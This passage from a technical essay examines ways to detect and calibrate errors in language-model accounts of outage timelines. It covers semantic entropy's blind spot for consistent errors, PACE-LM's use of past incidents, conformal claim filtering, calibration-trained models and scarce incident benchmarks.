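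The method looks for "confabulations" in the narrow sense of wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run, and its developers say plainly that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's default answer, and tested semantic entropy separately on consistent and varying errors:

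| Model | Science questions, varying errors | Science questions, consistent errors | Trivia, varying errors | Trivia, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The method was about as good as a coin toss at detecting consistent errors, and often worse, presumably because those errors show no disagreement while some right answers show a little. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but their consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If that trend continues, checking for disagreement will detect a shrinking share of errors.

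This is a serious weakness for timelines. A release followed by a failure suggests the same cause every time, so a model might well attribute the failure to version 2.4 in all ten samples.

Tan and colleagues' remedy was to train a classifier on a second model's internal activity as that model read the first model's answer, and to combine this classifier with a similar one for the first model. This raised the score for Llama's consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. The method works because the models they tested seldom shared such errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 14B consistently got wrong.

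Gaps in a timeline may be a less favourable case. A wrong trivia answer depends on what a particular model learned, but the order of events is in the evidence given to every model, so different models may make the same guess from the deployment coming first. In the banking study, the second model also made 11 of Luna's 12 true but unsupported guesses. Tan's tests would not have counted those guesses as errors, because the tests compare answers with the truth and not with the evidence a model was given.

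### Fifteen earlier incidents

Past outages can show how often a certain kind of explanation turns out to be right. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses them to estimate confidence in root causes that other models proposed. The method needs only the text of the proposed cause, so it works with models whose internals are secret.

For each new incident, a search finds the most similar past incidents, about 15 on average, among 98,308 at an unnamed company. GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether these give it enough evidence to judge the new case, and answers yes or no. It then rates the proposed cause against the causes recorded for the earlier incidents. To turn the scores from these two steps into a probability, the researchers used 2,000 further incidents to find the conversion with the lowest calibration error.

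The first score reduced calibration error on 3,000 test incidents. The error was between 0.053 and 0.084 with the full method, depending on which model had proposed the causes, and between 0.156 and 0.219 without the first score. When past incidents offered little evidence, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right ones too low.

The low calibration error is weaker evidence than it sounds, because always forecasting a model's overall accuracy, which ranged from 22% to 43%, would also have produced a low error. More reassuringly, people judged 86% of the GPT-4 causes that the method had rated between 80% and 100% to be clearly or very similar to the recorded cause. For the main results, though, GPT-4 decided whether a proposed cause matched the recorded one, so the same model proposed some of the causes, rated them and helped to grade the ratings.

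This approach can catch a gap that a model always fills the same way. If engineers attributed eight of the shop's 15 most similar outages to releases and seven to scheduled jobs, the estimator can reasonably rate the two causes about equally likely, however often the first model names version 2.4 as the cause. But if the engineers also blamed releases by habit, the estimate will have the same bias. The estimate also covers the root cause as a whole, so it can't show which step of the propagation path is weak.

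One of the researchers' examples shows a difficulty the estimator faces. Machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. The model blamed outdated firmware, a familiar cause of such trouble, but the real fault was in a function that assigns processors to groups. If no similar fault had occurred before, past incidents would have supported the firmware explanation.

### Removing claims until the rest is safe enough

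A company might prefer a fixed standard, such as timelines that are free of false claims at least 80% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, meet such a target by deleting doubtful claims. Applied to outages, the method would work like this:

1. Collect n past incidents, have a model write an account of each, and split the accounts into claims.
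2. Score every claim, for example by how many of five further accounts also make it.
3. Have people mark each claim true or false. For each account, find the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims.
4. Sort the n cut-offs from lowest to highest and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
5. In each new account, delete every claim that scores below that cut-off.

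With 50 incidents and α = 0.2, the calculation gives 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, so the company uses the 41st cut-off. If the new incident comes from the same population as the other 50, its own cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions, so it falls at or below the 41st with probability 41/51, about 80.4%. The guarantee holds even if the scores are bad, but the method then deletes more.

Mohri and Hashimoto's method raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claims from about 25% to 80% by removing around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, removing around a tenth of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims by about 15 percentage points. They annotated only 50 answers for each task.

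Deleting claims one at a time can leave others that make no sense without them. If the method deletes "version 2.4 leaked connections" but keeps "the restart cleared the leak", the reader doesn't know which leak the second claim means. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) fix this by having GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which others. Deleting a claim then also deletes everything that depends on it, and the guarantee covers whether all the remaining claims are both true and properly supported by earlier ones. On mathematics problems, they reached 90% by this stricter standard while keeping close to 80% of the claims.

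The arrows in such a graph differ from those in a propagation path, which run from cause to effect. In the model's story, the leak caused the exhaustion, but the claim that connections reached their limit at 10:02 rests on a log entry and should stay even if the claim about the leak is removed. A graph drawn from the causal story would remove both. GPT-4o also struggled with long answers that contained many claims, so it may also struggle with long attack chains. More recently, *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) builds on the same graphs and trains the scoring of claims, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) adapts the approach to scientific text in which a model corrects itself.

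When scores come from repeated samples, a link that the model supplies every time gets the top score, even if it is false. The guarantee still holds, but the method may have to delete every claim to meet it. Suppose 15 of the 50 past accounts contain a false claim with the top score. Only deleting everything makes those 15 accounts safe, so the 41st cut-off must be one of theirs, and the method will delete every claim from every new account. If only five past accounts contain such a claim, their cut-offs come after the 41st. The method may then keep false claims with the top score, and these errors count towards the permitted 20%.

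The proof works for any yes-or-no standard, so annotators checking a timeline could accept a claim only if the supplied records support it. A true but unsupported link would then rightly count as a fault.

### What the 80% doesn't cover

The guarantee is an average over incidents. If releases cause three-quarters of the shop's outages and scheduled jobs cause the rest, accounts could be free of false claims 95% of the time for release outages and 35% of the time for scheduled-job outages, and still meet the 80% target (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80). The 80% figure would badly mislead an engineer investigating an outage caused by a scheduled job.

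It is also an average over the sets of past incidents that the company might have collected, but the company has only one such set. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their small data sets, the success rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

Most importantly, the guarantee only holds if new incidents resemble the old ones. It can fail if the company adopts a different model, changes what it logs or rebuilds its checkout service. Attackers are a bigger problem because they may change their methods to avoid resembling earlier cases.

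Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested how easily the guarantee breaks. They set cut-offs using claims from GPT-4, then applied those cut-offs to text from a small Qwen model. Accuracy fell below the target, particularly at strict targets and on mathematics. They also replaced 10% to 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy dropped sharply as the share rose. When they also added enough false claims to the calibration set, accuracy returned to the target, but many more answers came out empty.

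Under filtering, an empty answer counts as a success because it contains nothing false. It resembles an abstention, but it doesn't identify what is missing or which record would help. Filtering also can't add information, so it can't add the sales report. Deleting the mention of the leak won't stop readers from inferring it when the release and the exhaustion appear next to each other.

### Training a model to say how sure it is

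The remaining approach is to train the model to state its confidence accurately as it writes. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 7B in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They first sampled many paragraphs on a topic and had another model merge them into one, which stated each claim with confidence that matched how often it appeared in the samples. They trained Llama to write such merged paragraphs. Then a simulated reader used each new paragraph Llama wrote to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and Llama's reward increased with the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

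The trained model was at least as accurate as versions trained only for accuracy, and much better calibrated. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, which it had not trained on. But a hedge can still leave out the truth. In a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, who was born in South Africa, the model wrote that it was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. A timeline that hedged between two versions of the checkout service would have the same fault.

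Newer methods mostly ask for a number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model reason, answer and state a probability q, then rewards it with

o − (q − o)²,

where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about version 2.4. If it states 60%, it earns 0.36 on average. If it claims certainty, it earns 0.20. Under the usual reward, which counts only right answers, it earns 0.60 either way. The researchers report that this usual reward often makes calibration worse.

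*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula in a different way. It takes a reward that depends on a confidence threshold, similar to the penalties Kalai and colleagues propose, and averages it over all thresholds. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the words a model uses to express confidence.

Two successors are better suited to timelines. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses stated confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer, so in principle a model could be sure of a root cause but unsure how it led to the symptom. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about several possible answers, which might lead them to include the sales report in the account.

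These rewards depend on whether a claim is true, not on whether the model's samples agree, so they can correct the model's confidence even when it always fills a gap the same way. A model that always blames releases and is right half the time gets the highest reward by stating 50% confidence. Band's first stage instead treats a claim that appears in every sample as certain, and only the second stage can correct that. Either way, the training questions have to include such cases, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a supported answer.

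Causal claims may be harder to calibrate than trivia. *EconCausal* (2025) asked GPT-4o about the effect of one economic factor on another. The model's confidence was much less accurate when the right answer was "none" or "mixed" than when the effect went clearly in one direction. In the checkout outage, "none" would mean that version 2.4 did not contribute, and "mixed" roughly corresponds to the release and the report each taking some of the connections.

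### Too few outages with a known answer

All these methods need cases with known answers, at least for testing. Conformal filtering needs a minimum number of them, because the allowed error rate α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of annotated incidents. A 95% guarantee therefore takes at least 19 annotated incidents and a 99% guarantee at least 99, all from the same population as the incidents the company will face. Zhang and colleagues had many thousands of incidents, but their data are private.

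*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is, by the researchers' account, the first public collection of incident reports for this kind of work. They considered nine cloud services and kept five: Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. They excluded three others because their reports gave too little detail about causes and repairs, and Amazon Web Services because it had published only 17 reports, though these were thorough. Many reports from the remaining five contained little more than a notice that the problem was over, and the researchers discarded any without a root cause or a repair.

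Two annotators marked the cause in each report. Their agreement was high for Azure and the two Google services (kappa between 0.89 and 0.91) and lower for GitHub and Atlassian (0.63 to 0.64). Agreement means that both found the same passage in the report. It doesn't show that the engineers who wrote the passage were right, and the data set has no grades for the separate links between cause and symptom. Leaving out reports without a cause, like screening injected faults, removes cases where abstaining may be the right answer.

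Fault injection can supply any number of known links, but faults injected into a demonstration shop differ from real outages. A cut-off or a trained confidence that works on the injected faults may therefore not work on real outages.

A company could build its own collection by recording the probability of each link when an engineer or model proposes it, then noting whether the link was correct once a later record shows this. To check within about ten percentage points whether links stated at 80% are correct 80% of the time, it would need roughly 60 of them (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) ≈ 0.10), and about as many again for other levels of confidence. The collection would over-represent outages with good records, because those are the ones whose links later evidence can confirm or rule out. For example, the leak in version 2.4 can't be counted unless someone finds the list of connections from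 10:02.
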